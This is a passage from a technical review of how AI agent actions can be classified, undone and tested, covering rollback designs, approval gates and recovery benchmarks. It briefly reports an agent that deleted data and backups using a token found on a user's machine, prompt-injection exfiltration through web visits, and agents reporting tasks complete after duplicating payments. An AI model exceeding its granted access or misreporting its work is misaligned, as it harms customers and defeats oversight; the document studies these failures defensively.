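In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had just created usually restored the database. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, so creating a table counts as compensable rather than restorable. If someone had added a row to the new table before then, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

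R4, the tool that changes existing rows, makes its changes permanent before it reports back, so a later command to cancel them had no effect. But the experimenters could restore the old values if they had saved them beforehand. They restored a row only if it still held the agent's value, so the reversal worked even when somebody had since changed a different row, and did nothing when somebody had changed the same one.

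#### Browser drafts

The browser experiment tested whether a draft survives when an agent closes the tab. It used Chromium, Firefox and Safari, with two drafts for each condition and one repeat.

| Where the draft was | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the closed tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, never saved | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box on a page that saves every keystroke | Recovered | Recovered |
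| Text box on a page that saved only the first edit | Recovered | Only the first edit recovered |
| Editor with formatting, never saved | Lost | Lost |

Reopening the page without restoring the closed tab recovered the final text only if the page had saved every keystroke. Some of these differences may come from the test setup rather than the browsers, since Waghmare and Sufi automated Chromium and Firefox without a visible window but operated Safari through its normal desktop interface. "Lost" means only that the tested method did not recover the text.

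The registry label for closing a tab is R3, and Sufi's review gave R4 to a related tool that closes the browser. Neither label fits a page that saves every keystroke, where the draft came back in every browser.

### Counting the approval requests

A classification that makes an agent stop too often may be impractical, so Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approval requests theirs would cause. In 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, they counted the calls at which their gate would have paused the agent for approval. The runs came from two public test sets. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an agent.

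Their gate requests confirmation before any call in R2 or above. It also tracks whether the agent has read data during the session. Once it has, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared this gate with a simpler rule that separates reads from writes, and with one that responds only to severe actions.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
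|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Reads and writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Five classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

The 29 harmful actions come from runs in which an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. They left out 18 other successful attacks because they could not identify the action. The gate's 11 extra catches all depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 of the harmful actions, the same number as the read-and-write rule.

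The gate would have made about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, more than Waghmare and Sufi had expected. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving a copy before file edits, which can move an edit down to R1, removed just one request from the ordinary runs.

The replay is a calculation on old recordings and does not run any agent again, so it cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether the people asked would have made good decisions.

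### The reversibility ratio of a task

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from a different problem: users change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: actions with no effect on the outside world; reversible actions, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete; compensable actions, such as booking a ticket, which it can cancel for a fee; and irreversible actions, such as settling a payment. The paper calls the first class "idempotent", a word that more often describes an action that is safe to repeat.

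They then give each task a reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools with no effect + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

If an agent has 12 tools and three of them send messages or pay money, its share of reversible tools is 9/12, or 0.75. The operator can calculate this ratio before the agent starts. Zhai and colleagues argue that a low ratio makes a task harder to change halfway, however good the model is, because no model can unsend an email. An operator can only reduce this difficulty by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until the end.

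They tested this with three simulated tasks, such as planning an event. Under their method, the agent goes back to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with a new request, compensates for it as far as possible, and continues from there. In one run, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had proposed an indoor dinner. The agent kept its eight earlier steps, such as searching for venues, and corrected only the message proposing the dinner.

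Over 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, against 11.41 when the agent cancelled everything and started again. An AI judge scored the quality of the results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

The evidence for the ratio itself is less clear. Zhai and colleagues compared their method with an ideal agent that knew about the change from the start. The ideal agent's lead grew from 0.19 points at a ratio of 1.0 to 0.77 at 0.75, then shrank to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. At the two lowest ratios, an agent that carried on with the new instruction without undoing anything scored as well or slightly better.

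The ratio ρ is based on the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of *n* steps, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* will carry unavoidable costs, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether it makes one payment a day or a thousand. The tests also used simulated tools with classes already assigned, so they did not check whether the classes were correct.

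A safety case could use the ratio to compare two designs for the same workflow, but not to support a claim about any particular action.

### POLAR: a recovery sequence before the action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate for agents that run on small models. The gate evaluates each tool call separately. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent makes a change, the gate combines these notes with the current records and searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It returns a candidate recovery sequence, which a person could inspect before approving the call, and a score from 0 to 1.

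The notes put each tool in one of five tiers. Most of these examples come from the airline version:

- **Exact inverse:** Another tool undoes the action completely. No airline tool qualified, because even rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number.
- **Reversible under a condition:** An agent that has changed the number of bags can change it back on the same reservation.
- **Compensable:** An agent can change a flight back, but the customer may have to pay a difference in price.
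- **Consumes something:** The agent spends a single-use travel certificate.
- **Outside effect:** The agent emails a certificate to a customer.

An exact or conditional inverse is scored by the confidence weight that the author of the notes gave it. For a compensable action, the program multiplies this weight by one minus the loss. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, for example, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The last two tiers score zero. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to zero. In the main experiment, the program blocked any call that scored below 0.80 or had no complete recovery sequence.

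Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with six models in three domains. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest models scored lower. Scores on the shop tasks mostly fell, and one model, gpt-oss-120B, dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, the gate most often refused calls for returns and exchanges, which many customers contact a shop to arrange.

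Kang and colleagues also tested the program with every tier removed except exact inverses. Because the airline has none, the program refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The airline gains may therefore come entirely from refusing more often, not from searching for ways to undo changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a task score does not measure how much harm the program prevented.

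The recovery sequences were never run, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest caution. For example, a soft reset looks like a sound way to undo a Git commit, but it fails during a merge.

### Why the class belongs to the action in its setting

The schemes classify even an email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that work through on-screen buttons and menus, likewise lists a mistaken notification as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi call a message to outsiders irreversible, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

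Disagreement over whether a sent email can be undone mostly disappears once people know what the email says. If an agent gives a customer the wrong time for an appointment, a prompt correction probably fixes the mistake. If it sends one patient's test results to another patient, a second email can't undo the disclosure. Both actions use the same tool, so a single reversibility label for that tool must either be wrong for one of them or be cautious enough to cover both.

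At least five things can change the class of an action while the tool stays the same:

- **What the call contains:** A database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads, but it can also run a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower a tool's class only for narrow forms of a call that they have listed as safe, and do not rely on the absence of dangerous words.
- **The state of the system:** A Git commit was restorable in an ordinary project but not during a merge.
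- **Who acts and by what route:** Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard, but not the PocketOS agent's direct request.
- **Time:** In Canonaco and colleagues' example, cancelling an order is cheap until the item ships.
- **What else the agent can do:** The Model Context Protocol project points out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent also reads web pages written by strangers and can send messages out, a hidden instruction on a page could make it find private emails and pass them on.

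An operator can lower an action's class by changing the setting, as Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows. To treat a file edit as restorable, the operator must state what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The system must confirm the copy before each edit, and the edit returns to its original class if the copy fails. A saved file cannot lower the class of a payment or of anything outsiders have received. The software checks that the operator has made these declarations and that the copy is confirmed, but not that the copy is complete or that no outsider has seen the change.

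In a safety case, "the file-editing tool is reversible" is too broad a claim to support. A reviewer could check a narrower one, such as "the agent can restore any draft invoice it edits in this folder for 30 days, provided that nobody has sent the invoice or edited it since". The reviewer can also use these conditions to look for defeaters. For example, somebody in accounts might have a rule that automatically sends finished drafts to customers, and the agent's edits to a draft would be irreversible once it was sent.

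## How does a rollback work, and where does it stop?

Suppose a refund agent starts paying some customers twice after an update on Monday. On Tuesday somebody notices and tells the engineers to roll it back, which could mean any of four tasks.

They could return the agent to the version that ran before Monday, with its old model, instructions and tools. This would stop new double refunds but would not recover the money customers had already been overpaid. It would also work only if the old version still exists, and a company that rents its model cannot count on that because the supplier may have withdrawn it.

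They could revert the agent's memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and the faulty version may have saved a note that a certain kind of order qualifies for two refunds. If that note remains, the old version may read it and repeat the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also counts task lists, permissions and stored credentials as part of an agent's lasting state. Its review of 435 works found more research on storing and retrieving this state than on recovering it.

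Operators could undo the refunds that were in progress. If the agent has marked an order as refunded but not yet sent the money, someone has to either send it or reopen the order.

Finally, they could try to recover the money that customers have already received. Restoring the company's data would not do this, so the company would have to ask for the money back or accept the loss. Anyone who writes "we can roll back the agent" in a safety case therefore has to specify which of these jobs they mean and give evidence for each.

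### Snapshots and checkpoints

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Copying every file each time would be slow, so many systems use a method called copy-on-write. At first the snapshot shares all its data with the live files. When a program changes a file, the system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot. This makes taking a snapshot almost instant, and the snapshot uses more storage only as files change.

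Restoring files is not always enough, because a running program may hold data in memory that it has not yet written to disk. A process checkpoint saves that memory so that the program can resume from the same point. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for agents. The system confines the agent's local work to a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Before recording a state, it waits for any running tool call to finish and then freezes the sandbox. Without the freeze, the files and memory could come from slightly different moments and together describe a state that never existed.

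A sandbox checkpoint covers only what is inside the sandbox. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring the sandbox would remove the report but leave the database changed. Some agent frameworks save little more than the conversation and task progress, and restoring these does not undo a database update either.

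### Logs and transactions

Databases protect their own data with transactions, which group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. For example, a transfer takes $100 from one account and adds it to another, and a crash between the two steps must not lose the money.

Many databases do this with a write-ahead log. The database records each change in the log before it alters the data. After a crash, it reads the log, completes the transactions that had committed (become permanent) and reverses the others.

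A program can cancel a transaction at any time before the transaction commits. But an agent's tool may commit a change before it reports back, as a SQLite tool did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. Undoing the change then requires a copy of the old values.

Guo and colleagues' software saves this copy automatically. It sits between the agent and the database. When the agent requests a change, the software copies the rows that are about to change, makes the change, and records which rows it affected. It does all this in one transaction, so the change cannot happen without its undo record. To reverse the change, it writes back the old rows and deletes any that the agent added. If it cannot make a request reversible, it rejects the request.

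The software keeps the reversing steps in an undo log and applies the newest first, because later changes can depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer record and then an order for that customer, the rollback has to delete the order before the customer record.

In tests on system and database administration, Planarian increased task time by only 1% to 3%. The prototype handles remote changes only in databases, and it guarantees that local and remote data stay consistent only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses. A shared customer database would often not meet that condition.

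### Sagas

One transaction cannot easily cover an airline, a hotel and a railway. Some protocols have every participant first promise to go ahead and then all commit together, but Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, point out that these need more coordination and can leave agents waiting while the outcome is uncertain.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, the saga, in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short transactions that commit one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

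The disadvantage is that other people can see the unfinished job. While a travel saga is running, the hotel lists the room as taken and may turn another guest away. Cancelling the booking later does not help that guest.

Chang and Geng use the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The table gives a four-step version with invented prices and cancellation terms. The first three bookings succeed, but the flight home has sold out.

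| Step | Price | Compensating action | Cost of undoing | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin | $700 | Cancel the ticket | $150 fee | A $550 refund that takes days to arrive |
| 2. Berlin hotel | $480 | Cancel before the deadline | Nothing | A $480 refund, and the traveller's details in the hotel's records |
| 3. Train to Cologne | $60 | Exchange the ticket for a voucher | $10 fee | A $50 voucher |
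| 4. Flight home from Cologne | $800 | None, because the booking failed | Nothing | Nothing |

The system first exchanges the train ticket for a voucher. It then cancels the hotel, which is free only before the deadline, and finally the flight to Berlin. The traveller paid $1,240, gets back $1,030 in cash and a $50 voucher, and loses the remaining $160.

If the system had tried to book the flight home first, the booking would have failed before the traveller spent anything. The designer should therefore put steps that are likely to fail early and steps that are expensive to undo late. The flight home could be both, so the designer has to weigh the chance that it sells out against the cancellation fee.

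Compensating actions also depend on good records. To cancel the hotel, the system needs the confirmation number, the price and the deadline. Chang and Geng save these outside the model's working text because models can lose track of details in long conversations.

### Idempotency keys

The fourth step may have succeeded after all. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, the traveller may pay for two flights home. If it cancels the other bookings instead, the traveller may be left with a flight home from Cologne and no way to get there.

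An idempotency key keeps a repeated request from charging a customer twice. The sender attaches a unique label to the request, and the receiving service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of processing the request again. Compensating actions, such as refunds, need keys too, or a repeated refund could pay the customer twice.

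Agents make this harder. An ordinary program resends the same request, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes the request again and may word it differently. A key calculated from its text would then not match. The software around the agent can avoid this by creating one key for each intended action and saving it before the first attempt.

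The key also has to survive a rollback. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions that had already gone through, including payments. They cite a benchmark, LIMBO, in which putting a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Keys work only if the receiving service supports them. Otherwise, before it retries or cancels anything, the agent has to find out from the service what happened.

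### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, applies sagas to groups of AI agents. It records what each agent did and which steps depend on which, so it can work out which steps to compensate after a failure. Separate agents check the results, since models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, friends are gathering for a wedding when an accident at 1:00 pm triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan that had a driver, Pat, leaving for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already picked up the passengers there and left. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a permanent log of completed actions, which a new plan cannot alter.

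The paper says that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but it also calls the schedule from OpenAI's o1 feasible. The paper gives no success rates. The problems involved rearranging schedules, with nothing to buy or cancel, so they did not test the travel bookings or their compensating actions. The results are some evidence that agents need a reliable record of the past, but they don't show how often a saga can be rolled back.

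### STRATUS and its undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

The system scores how bad the situation is, with a weight for each term:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity

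Before each attempt, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system measures the severity again, counting a complete crash as infinite severity. If the severity has increased, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the changes stay.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes the update and the severity returns to 15. Because each attempt either ends no worse than it began or is undone, no series of attempts can end worse than the original fault.

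This proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt is limited in length, and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the last assumption, the system refuses any action that has no matching undo. It also makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

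The undo agent is deliberately simple. It goes through the recorded actions in reverse order and restores the part of the system that each one changed. This is fairly easy on Kubernetes, a platform for running software on many machines. Engineers describe the state they want and the platform works towards it, so the undo agent can give Kubernetes the old description.

The rule has two gaps that would matter in a safety case. It limits severity only at the end of each attempt, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 in the middle. The score also does not count lost data. If a repair deleted customer records without triggering an alert, the severity could fall and the system would keep the change.

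Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark with simulated cloud services. They also removed parts of the method to see what difference each made.

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

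The best competing agent solved six. Failed repairs left the system worse off and made the next attempt harder, so retrying helped much more when the system first undid the damage.

STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench. In eight ITBench problems, however, it exploited artificial faults that disappeared when the affected software restarted, whereas real faults often would persist. The samples are small, and a model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might need fewer attempts. The comparison is still the clearest evidence among these systems that undo improves an agent's work, though a benchmark score does not measure how often the undo would restore a real service exactly.

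### The recovery systems of 2026

Wang and colleagues survey several newer systems, which differ mainly in how they handle effects on the outside world. AgentRewind restores the agent's context together with an environment that it controls. ACRFence records irreversible actions so that a restored agent receives the old result instead of repeating the action. A system by Zheng and colleagues uses a record of past actions to decide whether a restore is safe, and its method has computer-checked proofs. Cordon holds back outgoing effects until it has checked them.

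Each system depends on something it cannot guarantee itself. ACRFence depends on somebody identifying the irreversible actions correctly, and Zheng and colleagues' system depends on a complete record. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the systems removes the need to settle effects already released to other services.

The researchers also used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. By its assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made it again. The researchers have not yet measured how well the model's assessments agree with those of human readers. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming, and none of the runs changed an outside system, so recovery could be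 harder in work such as payments.

A restored agent therefore needs to learn from the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore the environment and the agent's working history but keep a separate memory of lessons, such as why the attempt failed. Their method looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, because going back further would discard good work. It raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks.

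Most of this evidence comes from tests. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in production, apart from agents that operate cloud services.

### Outside parties and failed compensations

*L3M* (2026) describes software that runs agents and labels their actions by how far it can undo them. The software can restore an agent's own branch of a Git project after a commit, although others may have seen the commit by then. It cannot undo a push, which copies the commit to a server for other people to use.

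Outsiders may also act on an agent's error before it is rolled back. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price at noon and the company restores the right one at 1 pm. Customers who ordered in between hold confirmations at the wrong price, and the company still has to decide whether to honour them, even though its database is correct again.

A compensating action can also fail. The hotel's cancellation service might be down, and the free-cancellation deadline might pass while the system keeps trying. If each of the three cancellations in the travel example works 98% of the time, and failures are independent, all three work about 94% of the time. STRATUS checks that an undo exists before it allows an action, but this doesn't guarantee that the undo will work. The operator therefore needs a rule for handling failures, such as retrying a limited number of times with the same idempotency key, then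 sending a named person a list of the bookings that are still active.

A rollback can also leave an agent's memory inconsistent with the world, so that the agent relies on changes that have been undone or repeats actions whose effects remain.

### When the backup goes too

All these methods need a saved copy or a log, and an agent may be able to destroy that as well. PocketOS lost its backups this way, because they were on the same storage volume as its live data.

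Undo records can have the same weakness. Planarian saves the old rows in the same transaction as the change, so they are probably in the same database and would be lost if the whole database were destroyed. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes an agent system, DeepSeek Harness, that kept its session log inside the same running program as the agent's tools. When the researchers introduced a fault, the system lost every session the fault affected.

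STRATUS moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, which protects the files only if the agent cannot also empty that volume. Checking the credentials that the company gave the agent may not be enough to show that it cannot, since the PocketOS agent used a token it had found on the user's machine.

That agent also sent its request straight to the cloud provider. Planarian and similar systems can undo a remote change only if the request passes through their software, so they could not have reversed this one. A safety case that relies on such a system has to show that the agent has no other route to the data. It also has to show that no credential within the agent's reach, including any that someone has left exposed, can delete the backups.

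## How is recovery tested before deployment?

Testers use fault injection to find out whether an agent can recover. They break a workflow on purpose at a chosen moment, for example by cutting the connection while the agent is paying an invoice, and then check what the agent and the software around it do next. They also run the same workflow from the same starting data without breaking anything.

Without an undisturbed run, called the control, a tester can't tell why an agent failed. An agent that can't pay an invoice under normal conditions will also fail when a fault is introduced, and that failure has nothing to do with recovery.

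### Lost acknowledgements

Suppose an agent renews a $1,200 subscription by sending a payment service a request with no idempotency key. *UndoBench*, a benchmark published in October 2026, distinguishes five moments when something can go wrong. The table applies them to this payment.

| Moment of the fault | State of the payment | Result if the agent sends the request again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service acts | No charge | One charge, as intended |
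| While the service is acting | Partly processed | The new request may collide with the unfinished one |
| After the charge, before the confirmation arrives | Charged | The customer pays twice |
| After the confirmation, before the agent saves it | Charged, but a restarted agent has no record of it | The customer pays twice |
| During a later refund | Charged, perhaps refunded | The customer may get two refunds |

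Engineers call the fault in the third row a lost acknowledgement. As with the flight home from Cologne, the agent sees only a timeout, which looks the same as the one in the first row, where retrying is the right response.

### What UndoBench measured

UndoBench has 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, including payments, databases, messaging and customer records. The researchers used 24 of them to develop and check the benchmark and kept 12 for the main study. They ran every task in pairs, one run with a fault and one without.

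Two programs then checked each run. One compared the final state, such as the database rows, with what the task required. The other went through a log of every change the agent had made to an outside system. The log is necessary because the final state can be correct even when the agent made a mistake. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but the log contains two charges.

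The researchers tested the checking programs on 72 invented cases, such as a doubled or missing change, and the programs classified all of them correctly. But every method first scored 0% for carrying out each action exactly once because the software had left a field empty, so the researchers recalculated the scores from the logs.

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The fault was always a lost acknowledgement. The study covered two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, with 20 repeats, for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs.

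Without a fault, the agents completed 2,406 of the 2,880 runs, or 83.5%. With the fault, they recovered in 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, or 46.7%. A run counted as a recovery only if it reached its goal with no effect missing or duplicated.

| Recovery method | Recovered, out of 802 runs the agents could otherwise do | Duplicated an effect, out of all 960 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
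| The same, with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with a local journal of changes | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal hardly helped because it recorded what the agent had sent, and the agent needed to know what the service had done.

### Why idempotency keys helped only some services

The average for idempotency keys hides large differences among the 12 services. Three honoured the keys, and there the agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing. Three others had their own protection, so a repeated request did no harm with or without a key. Git, for example, refuses a second release tag with the same name.

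The remaining six services ignored the keys and treated every request as new. In five of them, the agents duplicated an effect in all 400 runs. In the sixth, they duplicated one in 36 of 80 runs.

The gain came from two of the three services that honoured keys. With keys, recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. The third service, which sends notifications to other programs, had already recovered every time with simple retrying. Because the overall improvement of 10.7 percentage points comes from so few workflows, it could be due to chance.

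They later added key support to all 12 services and tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no run duplicated an effect. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent called any tool, because the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response.

A safety case should list, for each service the agent can write to, whether the service ignores a repeated request that carries the same key, and back this with a test that sends the same request twice. It should also cover separate requests that are wrongly treated as repeats. UndoBench calculates each key from the task and the contents of the request, so if a customer is owed two separate $20 refunds in the same task, both requests carry the same key and the service pays only one.

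### Faults at other moments

Llama 3.1 and 3.2 date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models a company would choose for payments in 2026, but better models did not close the gap. The two commercial models completed about 79% of the fault-free runs. After a lost acknowledgement, they recovered with simple retrying in only 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

The researchers also used the commercial models to compare faults at different moments. The table covers only the four workflows where a realistic fault could occur in the middle of a change.

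| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Lost acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the fault occurred before anything had changed, retrying was safe and the recovery method made no difference. When the fault left a change half-finished, sending the request again failed every time. Checking first worked only for a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new version was already running and only had to switch traffic to it. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked all further commands, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it, even if it could see the problem.

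The checking method also did well partly because of how the test was designed. In a separate run of the lost-acknowledgement test, it recovered every time in all 11 workflows that the agents could otherwise complete. In seven of these, it could not see whether the action had gone through, so it did not retry. This counted as success because the action had always gone through in this test. An agent that assumed every timed-out payment had succeeded would do equally well on the test, but in deployment it would miss payments that had failed.

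UndoBench tests whether an agent can finish interrupted work exactly once, but it has not yet tested undoing. It leaves out checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service, and sagas because the agents had no compensating actions prepared. It also has not tested faults during a compensating action. A company that relies on refunds or restored data has to test those separately.

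### What stronger models do

UndoBench's simple-retry method used a fixed rule to resend the request, while *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) let the models decide whether to resend it. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built LIMBO, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite on idempotency keys, and ran nine recent models through 25,930 trials on simulated services. Many faults came in pairs with the same error message. The service had carried out the request in one version but not in the other, so an agent could not pass by always assuming success.

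Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated only 0.5% of actions after a lost acknowledgement, because they nearly always checked what had happened before they retried. Two weaker models duplicated 18%. When Li added software that automatically resent failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. So UndoBench's high duplicate rates probably reflect the retry rule more than a strong model's judgement.

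Strong models failed when checking whether a request had gone through did not help. In one fault, the agent gave up waiting while its request was still on its way, and the service carried it out 90 seconds after it was sent. When the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, both took effect. The six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In another fault, the network delivered one request twice and reported success, so the agent had no error to react to. The duplicate rate was 74%.

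Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent checks for up to ten minutes, then sends the payment again if it finds nothing. If the original request arrives after 20 minutes, the agent cannot tell at the ten-minute mark whether it was delayed or lost, so it sends the payment again and the customer pays twice. A longer wait has the same problem unless somebody knows the maximum delay.

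Waiting worked when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking succeeded in 99% of runs. With delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. Attaching idempotency keys automatically succeeded in 94% and took a minute and a half. A company whose payment service doesn't accept keys should ask the supplier how long a request can stay in progress, which Li notes few services document.

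Every task in LIMBO ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models duplicated noticeably more actions. The instructions in a recovery test therefore need to match those the deployed agent will receive.

### What to measure

A test can find no duplicates and still leave the company unable to tell whether a payment went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) demonstrated this by replaying 96 recorded model responses to 24 invented cases through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after an action took effect.

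One version lacked only the step that checks the target system after a crash to find out what happened. In all 100 crashes just after an action, this version could not tell whether the action had taken effect, while the complete version could every time. Neither version duplicated any actions, so a company that counted only duplicates would rate them equally.

A safety case needs at least five measures:

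- **Recovery success:** This is the share of interrupted runs that end correctly, among tasks the agent can do without a fault. The share of all interrupted runs belongs beside it. In UndoBench's main study these were 46.7% and 39.0%, and customers experience the second figure.
- **Duplicated and missing effects:** Testers should count these in the receiving system's own records. In 90% of the LIMBO runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li counts a double charge even if the agent refunds it later. Outcomes that nobody can determine need a separate count.
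- **Data lost:** A restore discards whatever people or programs saved after the last copy. Engineers set a limit on this, called the recovery point objective. If the limit is 15 minutes, hourly backups are not enough.
- **Time to recover:** The clock should start when the fault happens. Xu's software recovered in a median of 0.28 seconds on a Linux machine and 1.09 seconds on a Windows one, but Xu timed only successful recoveries and started the clock when recovery began.
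- **Other people's later work:** In *Can You Undo It?*, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A tester can check for this by having a second person change the same records between the agent's action and the undo.

Recovery time includes the time it takes to notice the fault, which many tests skip because they begin with an error message. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a checking tool flagged something wrong in only 29, and no response completely removed the error. They also cite a test of agents on 2,250 computer desktops that were already in a wrong state, where the highest recognition rate was 44%. A recovery test for a refund agent should therefore include wrong refunds that produce no error message.

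The safety case should also cover how recovery can slow or stall the agent's work. Xu's complete version handled actions at about one-seventh the speed of the version without protection. It also marked an action as finished only if it could save a record of it, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved. For a hospital's medication orders, stopping might be worse than continuing with an incomplete record, so the operator has to choose between the two in advance.

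Researchers have rarely published measurements of how well recovery works. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The figure of 27 is an estimate, because two people classified a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as including rollback. It includes reverting an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three.

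The survey covers work up to June 2026, so it predates UndoBench, LIMBO and Xu's study. Those three have begun to fill the gap for interrupted actions, but not for restoring corrupted data.

### How many tests a claim needs

The reasoning that lets a nuclear analyst turn 3,000 successes in a row into a claim about the failure rate works for an undo procedure too. To claim with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less often than *p*, a tester needs enough successes, *n*, to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 5%:

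n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The undo fails less than 10% of the time | 29 |
| Less than 5% | 59 |
| Less than 1% | 299 |
| Less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |

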